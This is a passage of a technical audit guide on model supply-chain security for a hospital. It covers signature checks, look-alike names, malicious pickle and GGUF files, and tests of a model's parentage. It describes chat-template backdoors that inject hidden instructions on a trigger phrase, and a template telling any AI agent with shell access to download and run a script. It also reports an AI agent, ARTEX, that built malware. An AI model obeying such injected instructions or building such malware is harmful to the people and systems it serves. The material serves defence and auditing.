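If a rogue employee signs a false release in the company's name, the log will contain a public entry that the company can find. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing tool, therefore advises developers to watch the log for their own identity, and a developer that never does so gains little from it. A developer could still sign two versions of a model and send them to different customers. Both would pass the check, but both would also be in the log for anyone to find. Google, which helped to build the tool, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it argues that the log guarantees every user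 the same model.

### Checking the hospital's download

Suppose the developer had signed its release and the community account that replaced the chat template had left the signature file in the republished folder. The auditor gets the developer's signing identity from the developer's website, not from that folder, and runs the checking tool on the folder.

The tool first confirms that the developer signed the manifest. It then hashes every file on the mirror and compares the results with the manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

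| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the mirror | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 30 weight files | 9f2c…41 | 9f2c…41 | Match |
| Other 29 weight files | 29 values | The same 29 values | Match |
| config.json | 03ad…b8 | 03ad…b8 | Match |
| tokenizer.json | e671…5c | e671…5c | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | 5be0…7a | c813…0d | Altered |
| helper.py | None | 77a4…e2 | Unlisted |

The folder as a whole fails the check, but the auditor can report more usefully that the weights are the developer's and the chat template isn't. The developer's signature gives no information about helper.py, which could be a harmless script or a program that attacks the server. The auditor has to read the chat template and helper.py before anyone loads the model.

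A careless setting could have hidden the extra file. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added an option to ignore files that are missing from the manifest, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The same version can also skip files that the signer chose to leave out. Some exclusions are reasonable. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, tells users to ignore the bookkeeping files that the version-control system Git creates. But the signature doesn't protect excluded files, so the auditor should record every exclusion.

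The auditor should also test the verification tool. Sigstore fixed a bug in version 1.0.1 that had made the command-line program report success even after a failed check. An automated system that looked only at the final result would have accepted an altered model. Red Hat's engineers demonstrated a simple test. They signed a small IBM model, deleted config.json and ran the check again, which failed as it should.

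Checking the files once on arrival isn't enough, because someone could alter them on the mirror the next day. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying files right after download and again just before loading them into memory. The group could run the second check when its training server copies the base model from the mirror.

### The hub's hash, the hub's signature and the developer's signature

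Hugging Face and other hubs may display a hash beside a file. A hub can also sign each upload itself. In a design from OpenSSF, the hub confirms the uploader's account, obtains a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, signs the model and shows the signing status on the model's page. Publishers would not have to handle keys, so many more models would probably be signed. A developer's own signature takes more effort but protects against more attackers.

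The table assumes that the customer makes the check and rejects any folder that fails it or has no signature.

| Does it stop this attacker? | Hash shown on the hub | Signature made by the hub | Signature made by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who alters a copy on a mirror or in transit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who steals the publisher's hub account | No | No | Yes |
| An intruder who can change the hub's files and web pages but can't sign | No | Yes | Yes |
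| An intruder who controls the hub's signing system too | No | No | Yes |
| An insider who alters the weights before the developer signs them | No | No | No |

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A customer whose only evidence that the files are the ones the developer released comes from the hub has nothing else to rely on when the hub is compromised.

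CoSAI argues that a developer's signature eliminates the risk of a hub altering the model. That holds only if the customer already knows that the developer signs its releases. Otherwise an attacker can delete the signature file, and the altered folder will look like any other unsigned model. The group should keep a list of developers that sign, with the identity each one signs with, and treat a missing signature from any of them as a failure.

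A signature doesn't protect against changes made before signing. CoSAI therefore wants developers to sign as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and to sign again at publication. If a developer signs only at publication, an insider could alter the weights before then, and the developer would sign the altered version.

### Which developers sign their models

Nvidia has gone furthest in signing its models. According to CoSAI, it has put an OpenSSF signature on every Nvidia model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It marks these models with a "Signed" badge and provides a public certificate for checking the signatures. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but describes this as experimental and warns that the procedure may change. HiddenLayer, a security firm that worked on the OpenSSF format, reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping signatures for its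 Kaggle hub.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits, the recorded changes to a repository. A signature proves who made a change, but it is stored in the repository's history, so a customer who receives only a copy of the folder can't check it. When OpenSSF launched its model-signing tool in April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) complained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Hugging Face or Kaggle indicated whether an upload matched what its developer had trained. Nobody appears to have counted how many public models have a developer's signature today.

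The hospital's auditor may therefore find that the base model has no signature. The next best check is to compare its files with those in the developer's official repository, ideally with the developer confirming the hashes by another route, such as a signed email. This is weaker evidence than a signed release, but it would still reveal the altered template and the extra file.

### Look-alike and abandoned names

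A customer who mistakes an impostor for the developer can check the files correctly and still get the wrong ones. Attackers have long registered names that resemble those of well-known companies. This happened first on hubs for ordinary software, and Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes it on Hugging Face.

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a recent case involving fake versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September 2026, and after Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. The fakes had over 32,000 downloads, of which qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 by 28 October. That repository contained no model, only a script that installed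 a hidden cryptocurrency miner.

The hub's automatic scanners missed the threat, but a glance at the listed file sizes would have raised doubts, because even a model with 100 million parameters needs about 200 MB at 16 bits per parameter. Pluto Security cautions that the number of downloads isn't the number of infected servers, because automated systems may download a file many times and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

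A substituted model is harder to notice when it uses an abandoned name, because the name is exactly right. A model's name on Hugging Face combines the account name and the model name, as in DentalAI/toothfAIry, an invented example from *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). Saraf and Balassiano found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again and upload a different model at the old address.

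If the original owner had deleted everything, users would see an error until the attacker registered the old name. A transfer is more dangerous. Suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so everyone's software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same software downloads the attacker's files.

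Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They looked for models that Vertex AI still offered although the accounts behind them no longer existed, registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server. Deploying it through Vertex AI gave them access to the environment running the model. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. After their report in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models without an owner, but in September the two researchers still considered the general problem unsolved.

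A developer's signature would stop this attack, because the new owner of the account can't sign as the old developer. A hub's signature might not, because a hub that identifies publishers only by account name would sign the impostor's upload as DentalAI. A hub that signs uploads should never reissue a name, or should include a permanent account number in the publisher's identity.

The auditor can check for this quickly by opening the address for each model name in the group's code and noting whether it works, gives an error or redirects to another account. If it redirects, the auditor checks whether the old account still exists. Saraf and Balassiano found such names in default settings, comments and example notebooks as well as in the main code, so the search should include all of these.

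### Pinning an exact version

When software requests a model from a hub by name alone, it normally gets the latest version. Pinning means requesting a particular commit. The commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents and history, so a later change produces a new identifier. If an attacker takes over an abandoned name and uploads different files, a pinned request will fail instead of fetching them.

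Pinning also helps when the original publisher turns out to be malicious. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a publisher who made repositories more dangerous with a later update. But pinning doesn't fix any problems already in the chosen version. A pinned version also doesn't receive corrections, so somebody at the hospital has to read the developer's notices and decide when to move to a newer one.

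Git normally computes its identifiers with SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the group should record the SHA-256 hash of every file as well as the commit. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a copy in storage the customer controls, which the group already does with its mirror.

### After a conversion or fine-tune

The developer's signature applies only to the files the developer signed. When the group merges its adapter into the weights, the values change and so do the file hashes. Converting the merged model to 4 bits produces another new file. The signature check will fail on both, even if every engineer did exactly what the records describe, so a failed check doesn't show whether a conversion was honest or malicious.

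CoSAI's answer is for whoever changes a model to sign the new version. It describes three stages of maturity. At first, an organisation signs each model as a single object. Later it links the signature on each model to those on the models it came from, and eventually it adds signed details about training and testing that software can check against the organisation's rules. For the hospital's conversion, a useful signed record would include:

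- the hashes of the input weights and the output file
- the conversion tool, its version and its settings
- the identity of the person or system that ran the job
- the hash of the signed record for the previous step

Who signs the record matters as much as what is in it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, grades records of how software was built. At build level 1, a record exists but would be easy to fake. At level 2, the service that ran the build signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the people who run them. A hospital engineer's notes on converting the model on a laptop would reach level 1 at best. Records signed by a locked-down conversion server would be much better evidence.

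*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor can start with a single discharge letter and work back through the deployed model, the conversion and the original weights to the training data. The paper is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard, and the draft was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

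For conversions, Sharif would record how far the rounded weights in each layer differ from the originals, and reject a model if the differences are unusually large. This would catch someone who replaced a layer with very different weights. It would probably miss an attacker who prepared the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out harmful behaviour, because the differences would look normal.

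The hospital can't build the full chain on its own, because the developer would have to sign a record of the training data and the community account would have to sign its change to the template. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean suggests keeping the signatures of the developer, the hub and later holders side by side as a model moves, which would help if everyone took part. For this model, it would be easier for the hospital to remove the community account from the chain by downloading the developer's original folder and deciding for itself whether it wants the other template.

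### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a particular identity approved these files and that nobody has changed them since. The developer could still have trained the model badly or planted a backdoor before signing it. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can also sign a claim about its model, such as that it scored 90% on a medical test. The customer then knows who made the claim and can hold the developer to it, but still has to decide whether to believe it.

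A signature could help a developer show that somebody else altered the files, but if the signed model itself was defective, the signature would help prove that the defect was the developer's. CoSAI also suggests that signing makes developers immune to negligence claims when a model fails, which is therefore a poor argument for signing.

### Replacing keys and algorithms

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used on the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the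 first half of 2027.

An auditor can't tell from the joint statement whether the signatures on models are at risk. Many of them could depend on elliptic-curve keys, since Sigstore's documentation uses one in its example and Sharif's draft requires them. The statement doesn't make clear whether elliptic curves have the newly found weaknesses. According to Sharif's draft, its signatures would not withstand a quantum computer, but a later version will include a post-quantum option.

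The audit needs to establish how quickly the group could replace its keys and algorithms. The group first needs a list of the algorithms it depends on, including those that Sigstore's certificate authority and log use for their own signatures. It also needs to know who could re-sign its approved models and whether its servers can be set to refuse the old algorithm. A server that keeps accepting the old algorithm alongside the new one would still accept signatures forged with the old one.

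The group should also save the hashes of its approved files now, somewhere few people can write to. If someone later learns to forge signatures, a false manifest could look as though the developer had signed it years ago, but it wouldn't match the hashes the hospital recorded in 2026. This protection would last as long as SHA-256 remains secure. The auditor can then ask the engineers to rehearse on a spare server by replacing the signing key, signing the 4-bit model again and confirming that the server rejects the old signature.

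## Checking the files for hidden code and hidden instructions

By comparing hashes, the hospital's auditor found an altered chat template and an unlisted script named helper.py, neither of which the developer released. Both may be harmless, but the auditor has to check them before anyone loads the model, because some model files run a program when opened and a chat template can change every prompt the model reads. A folder with a valid signature needs the same checks.

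### Why opening a model file can run a program

Software saves a trained model by converting it to bytes, and loads it by rebuilding the model from those bytes. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for training models, saves models by default in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some of these instructions call functions by name, and the ordinary loader carries them all out. An attacker can add a call that deletes files or copies passwords, and it will run during loading, before the model is used. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists several other formats with the same weakness, including joblib, dill and HDF5.

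Pickle is now uncommon in new models, but older models keep its download figures high. *DITTO* (2026) examined recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. These download figures probably overstate how many people load a pickle, because publishers who move to a safer format often leave the old file beside the new one, as *PickleBall* (2025) points out. The leftover file is still a risk if someone's software loads it.

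Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked arbitrary instructions in a pickle from running. An engineer can turn this protection off to get an old model working, so the auditor should check the version and also search the group's code for that setting.

### Repositories that ship their own code

When a release includes its own Python code, an entry in config.json can direct the loading software to it. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to ignore this code unless the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Turning it on gives a stranger's code the same access to the machine that the engineer loading the model has.

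In 2026 the security firm Zafran found ways around this safeguard in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could arrange a repository to pass the check and still run code. One variant required the attacker to change the configuration within a gap of about 0.3 seconds. Another bypassed the check completely when the model was loaded from a local copy, as it is on the hospital's servers. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, fixed these flaws. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, the library the hospital is more likely to use for a language model, and Hugging Face had acknowledged it by late July. The auditor should find out whether the group's version has a fix. Leaving the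 setting off is sensible, but removing unneeded Python files from the folder is safer.

On 24 November 2026, JFrog, a software security firm, reported an attack that used several of these routes at once. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. Python files and two pickle files in the upload contained a program that stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the model. The chat template also tried to run code on the server.

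Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. From these, JFrog learned that the publisher was an AI agent named ARTEX, built for attacking computer systems and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

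PyTorch's default setting would have blocked the pickle files. The restricted template engine in transformers would have blocked the template, but some inference servers have no such restriction. The stolen data left through Hugging Face, which a model server may have good reason to contact. The hospital should let its servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### What safetensors and GGUF files can hold

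Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove the danger of pickle. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each tensor (a block of weights) with its name, number type and position. The rest of the file is the numbers in those tensors. The format has no way to call a function. The loader rejects a file that is longer or shorter than its header declares, so a file with a program appended to it will not load.

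Anyone can use Hugging Face's conversion tool to make a safetensors version of a public PyTorch model. The tool then proposes the new file to the repository's owner. Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignored these proposals, so a customer who wants an old model may find a safer copy in an unaccepted proposal.

GGUF is the usual format for quantised models that people run on their own machines. One GGUF file holds the weights, the tokenizer, the settings and usually the chat template, but customers need a tool to extract the template before they can read it. Programs such as llama.cpp read the parts of the file that its header points to and ignore everything else, including any extra bytes at the end.

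| What is in the folder | Can loading it run the publisher's code? | What the auditor has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | Whether a safer version exists |
| Safetensors file | Not by design | The other files in the folder, including the template |
| GGUF file | Not by design | The template inside the file, and any bytes after the last tensor |
| Python files | Yes, if the software loads them | Every line |

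Even a file in one of the safer formats can exploit bugs in the software that reads it. *Bleeding Llama*, for example, describes how a malformed GGUF file could make the program that reads it leak the contents of its memory. Updating the loading software is therefore part of the defence, even for a hospital that accepts only the safer formats.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

Most chat templates are written in a programming language called Jinja. If the server runs them without restrictions, a malicious template may be able to take control of the server. A restricted engine prevents this, but it still lets templates add text to the conversation, because that is their purpose. A malicious template can therefore add an instruction that the user never sees.

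Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested templates that add an instruction only when the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the trigger:

- trigger present: the model reads the hidden instruction followed by the normal text
- trigger absent: the model reads exactly the normal text

They ran 18 models with clean and altered templates, with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions in each condition. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers, which in a discharge letter could mean a wrong dose that looks natural. Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% with both the altered template and the trigger, and barely changed in the other conditions. Accuracy for one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, fell to 0.2%. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for his son, a model with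 a clean template correctly answered the priesthood, but with the altered template and the trigger it answered medicine.

The attack also worked on AI agents, which can take actions as well as write. In one set of tests, two of the three models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. The third did so in 19%, but it usually failed because it kept working on the user's task or ran out of room to reason, not because it refused. A standard defence against malicious text in emails and web pages made no measurable difference, because the template adds its instruction in a place the defence doesn't cover.

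Ordinary tests would probably miss a template altered this way, but an auditor can read the template, unlike the weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the developer's original. They consider this impractical across a whole hub, because many organisations change their templates for good reasons and every change would be flagged. The hospital has only one template to check, and an engineer could probably compare it with the original in an afternoon.

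### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Real attackers have now used this method. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, writing for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these held GGUF models, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day, which is an upper limit on the number of people affected.

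The account Mir2k published two of the five files. Each had an 11.47 MB Windows program after its last tensor, in a part of the file that model software never reads. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and give an outsider control of the computer. The chat template included an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command, and the program ran only if the user copied and executed that command.

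Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. An auditor who read the template on the 24th would have found nothing wrong with it, though checking the file's length would have exposed the extra program. Anyone who downloaded a model before the change has the program without the command that starts it. If a customer approves the first version without pinning it, its servers may later fetch the second, which includes the command.

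The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with no hidden program in them. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days, but copies remained elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files still available on Ollama, another download site, on 29 November, and confirmed the match by its hash. An auditor who searches only for the five repository names would miss this copy. Searching by hash also finds renamed copies on the group's servers and in its backups.

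The count of five bad models in more than three million is reassuring, but it is a minimum. The scan covered a single day, two days after Hugging Face disabled the repositories JFrog had found. It could count only models that matched its rules, and Fogel and colleagues describe ways to disguise a trigger so that pattern-based scanners miss it. The scan also couldn't detect behaviour trained into the weights.

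Other scans have produced different counts. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models in early 2026 and found none malicious. *Canary*, a small project that scanned 185,000 models, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty could run code on a vulnerable server, and four manipulated the model's answers. At least one of the four was in a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been someone's experiment. The scans happened at different times and used different definitions, so the counts don't show whether attacks are becoming more common.

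### The checks in order

The auditor should do the checks that open nothing first, and load the model only after it has passed them. For the letters model, the order would be:

1. **Refuse unsafe formats.** The group accepts weights only as safetensors or GGUF and deletes any pickle copies from the folder. If a model exists only as a pickle, an engineer converts it on a machine with no network connection and nothing worth stealing.
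2. **Read the configuration, the code and the template.** The auditor looks in config.json for entries that point to Python files and reads any that they name. In the template, the main warning signs are conditions that test the user's words, sentences addressed to the model, web addresses, encoded text and invisible characters. For a GGUF file, the auditor extracts the template from the file itself, because the one on the web page may differ.
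3. **Compare the file's length with its declared contents.** In a GGUF file, the weights should end where the last tensor ends. Anything after that needs an explanation. The Mir2k program would add only 0.03% to the hospital's 36 GB file, so nobody would notice it from the size on a web page, but the subtraction exposes it immediately.
4. **Scan the folder.** Tools such as PyPI's *c4nary* examine templates, settings and Python files without running them. The auditor records the tool's version and which files it read.
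5. **Load the model on an isolated machine.** The machine has no patient data, real passwords or internet access. The auditor logs every new process, every file the software writes and every attempt to connect elsewhere. A quiet test is weak evidence, because the Mir2k program looked for signs of a test machine before it went any further.
6. **Rebuild a clean file.** The group writes the tensors it has checked into a new file and adds a template it has read. The group then signs the new file itself.

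Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can check a GGUF file and rebuild it without changing the weights. KIberblick hadn't tested it and warned that the tool's code had been public only since 27 November, so the hospital should read that code and run the tool on the isolated machine. The hospital could avoid the problem by making its own 4-bit file from the developer's safetensors release, as its engineers already do after fine-tuning. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) also suggests giving the model software a reviewed template as a separate file, so that it ignores the one inside the GGUF.

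The two suspicious files are easy to deal with. The hospital's config.json matches the developer's, and the developer's release has no helper.py, so the model almost certainly doesn't need it. The group can keep a copy as evidence, remove the file from the mirror, and restore the developer's template. The auditor still has to find out whether anyone has already run helper.py or used the altered template, because cleaning the folder doesn't undo anything the script has already done on a server.

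If the answer is yes and the file is malicious, KIberblick advises disconnecting the computer from the network, preserving the evidence, and changing passwords from a different machine. A hospital subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, must also work out quickly whether it has a breach to report.

### What a scanner's alert is worth

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a scanner catches every malicious model and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. If someone ran it over the 226,310 GGUF repositories, and the five that Düzgün found were the only bad ones, then:

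false alarms = 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226

share of alerts that are real = 5 ÷ (5 + 226) ≈ 2%

An alert still raises the probability that a randomly chosen repository is malicious from about one in 45,000 to about one in 46. That justifies keeping the model off the servers while somebody reads the flagged file, but not accusing the publisher of an attack.

The hospital's folder, however, comes from a little-known account that changed the template and added a script. If one in a thousand such folders were malicious (an invented figure), the same alert would have about an even chance of being real. The auditor should therefore consider where a model came from when deciding how seriously to take an alert.

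If a second scanner had the same error rate as the first and made independent mistakes, it would reduce the 226 false alarms to about 0.2. But scanners often search for similar patterns, so they tend to be wrong about the same files. Having a person read the flagged text is usually a better second check. It takes less time than you might expect from the number of alerts, because thousands of models share the same template. Hodgkinson reduced about 156,000 models to roughly 50 distinct templates worth reading.

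Hugging Face's labels also need interpretation. Among 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, *DITTO* counted 5,840 marked "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A hospital that accepted only "safe" files would exclude about a third of the total, many of them probably harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside a model file isn't always malicious. The hub runs several scanners and displays the most severe result, which catches more attacks but also passes on every scanner's false alarms.

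A clean result can be even more misleading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the hub labeled malicious test files "Safe" even though none of its scanners could read their format. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The hub's antivirus program covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick. The hospital's base model comes in 30 weight files of nearly 5 GB each, so the antivirus program would check none of them. Fogel and colleagues uploaded a model with a malicious template, and it passed every scan on the hub. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the files that Düzgün found.

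A clean scan result is no evidence against an attack if the scanner can't read the file or doesn't look for that attack. The auditor's report should specify which version of which tool read which files, what the tool could have detected, and who read the template, rather than say that the model "passed a security scan".

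## Testing which model a set of weights descends from

The matching hashes show that the hospital's base weights came from the developer, but not where the developer got them. The developer may have trained the model from scratch, starting with random weights, or it may have further trained another company's weights. Hashes can't distinguish these cases, because further training changes them. To identify a parent model, the auditor has to compare the weights themselves or the models' answers.

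### Why the true parent matters

A child model tends to share its parent's flaws. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used an automatic method to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, on several pretrained models. They tried the prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each model and found that these had inherited the weaknesses. An attacker who can download the parent can therefore prepare an attack in private and use it on the hospital's model.

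A security advisory about such a flaw would normally name the parent model, so the hospital would need to know its own model's real ancestry to realise that the advisory applied. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes the same problem in large organisations, which may have to withdraw, retrain or strengthen every model built on a faulty base. Licence conditions also continue to apply to the weights, whatever name the latest publisher gives them.

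Publishers sometimes get a model's ancestry wrong or hide it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that in June 2024 the Llama3-V project turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Skilled volunteers uncovered such cases.

### What the small files reveal

The easiest evidence to get is on the model's page. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but publishers can leave it empty and nobody checks what they enter. According to a measurement that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, more than 60% of the models on the hub have no parent listed. If the publisher lists one, the auditor can test that claim.

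A match between two models' configuration files is weak evidence of descent, because developers often copy a successful architecture and train it from scratch. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists seven independently trained models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A mismatch doesn't rule out descent either, since a publisher can remove or duplicate a model's layers.

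The tokenizer can be a better clue, especially if it contains the same unusual entries in the same order as the suspected parent's. But a developer can legitimately reuse a tokenizer for a new model, and a publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can change it. The auditor should use these files to list possible parents, then test the weights.

Similarity between two sets of weights can be misleading evidence that one descends from the other. On 1 January 2026 Seokhyun Ko, chief executive of PsionicAI, accused the Korean company Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Ko had found that parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small group that rescales values inside the model, were 96.8% similar. Asiae's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage disclosed its full training record at a public session the next day and argued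 that these weights are similar in any two language models. Ko apologised on 3 January.

A lower similarity score can be stronger evidence than a higher one if unrelated models rarely reach it. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir explain that unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

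### Comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build the comparison group from the model itself. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test is meant to reject, is that two models started from independent sets of random numbers. Such models count as independent even if they had the same training data.

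The test relies on a symmetry among a language model's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and each unit computes one intermediate number. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's answers. The random starting numbers are equally likely in any order, and the usual training methods work the same way on every unit, so a shuffled copy of model A is as likely a result of A's training as A itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

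To compare A with another model, B, the auditor:

1. measures the distance between the weights of A and B
2. makes T randomly shuffled copies of A and measures the distance from each of them to B
3. counts the copies that are at least as close to B as the real A is, and calls this number k

The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, is then (ignoring the random tie-breaking):

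p = (k + 1) ÷ (T + 1)

If B is unrelated to A, the real A could rank anywhere among the T + 1 versions. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, unit 500 in B still resembles unit 500 in A. Shuffling destroys this correspondence, so the real A comes first and k is zero.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture, which form 210 pairs. Public records showed that 69 pairs were related and 141 were independent. With T = 99, the related pairs got the smallest possible p-value, 0.01. Comparing the models' outputs directly worked less well. For example, Llama 2's outputs differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately.

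A p-value of 0.01 is good enough for one pair but not for 210. If the auditor accepted every pair at that level, about 141 × 0.01 = 1.4 independent pairs would look related by chance. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match at or below 5%:

required p-value = 0.05 ÷ 210 ≈ 0.00024

1 ÷ (T + 1) ≤ 0.05 ÷ 210, so T ≥ 4,199

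Testing 210 pairs with about 4,200 shuffled copies each requires roughly 880,000 comparisons of entire models. The hospital's auditor needs fewer. For instance, T = 739 shuffled copies per pair would be enough to compare one base model with 37 possible parents.

A faster version, the order test, needs no shuffled copies. It pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar unit in B, then measures whether the paired units appear in the same order. The distribution of this measure is known for independent models, so the software can convert it directly into a p-value and combine the results from all the layers. The related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. The chance that the auditor is wrong is far higher than that, because a file could be mislabelled.

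The order test also works on models the size of the hospital's. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, shares ancestry with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two other models with the same architecture had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54, so the test found no link between them and Llama 2. The test still works after long fine-tuning. Llemma is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on, and its p-value was negligible.

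### Rearranged and pruned models

A publisher can defeat both of these tests by fine-tuning a model and then shuffling its hidden units. The model answers exactly as before, but its units no longer line up with the parent's, so a large p-value doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. Shuffling doesn't make the tests more likely to falsely match an innocent developer's model.

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this situation. In most current language models, each feedforward layer has two input matrices, called gate and up, and multiplies their outputs unit by unit. Someone who shuffles one matrix must shuffle the other the same way, or the model stops working. The two-matrix test runs text through both models, pairs their hidden units by the gate outputs, and pairs them again by the up outputs. If the models share ancestry, the two pairings agree.

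The test also works on models of different shapes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. In a harder trial, the researchers replaced individual layers of a fine-tuned Llama 2 with layers twice as wide, which they had trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test still detected the connection.

The two-matrix test has not been proven to give an exact p-value, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. The researchers also trained two OLMo models that differed only in their random starting numbers and the order of the data. At the last of four checkpoints, the two-matrix test gave 0.027, which an auditor could mistake for a significant result, but one value that low is unsurprising when four tests are run at four checkpoints.

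### What *Training Leaves Traces* measures

Thakur and Khoury use a score that doesn't change when a model's hidden units are shuffled. Most language models consist of blocks that each add a correction to the numbers passing through them. For each block, their method multiplies the output matrix by the input matrix to get a square matrix, M, in which any shuffle of the hidden units cancels out.

Training tends to concentrate M along its diagonal, in related and unrelated models alike. The method therefore subtracts the average diagonal value and keeps the remainder, R:

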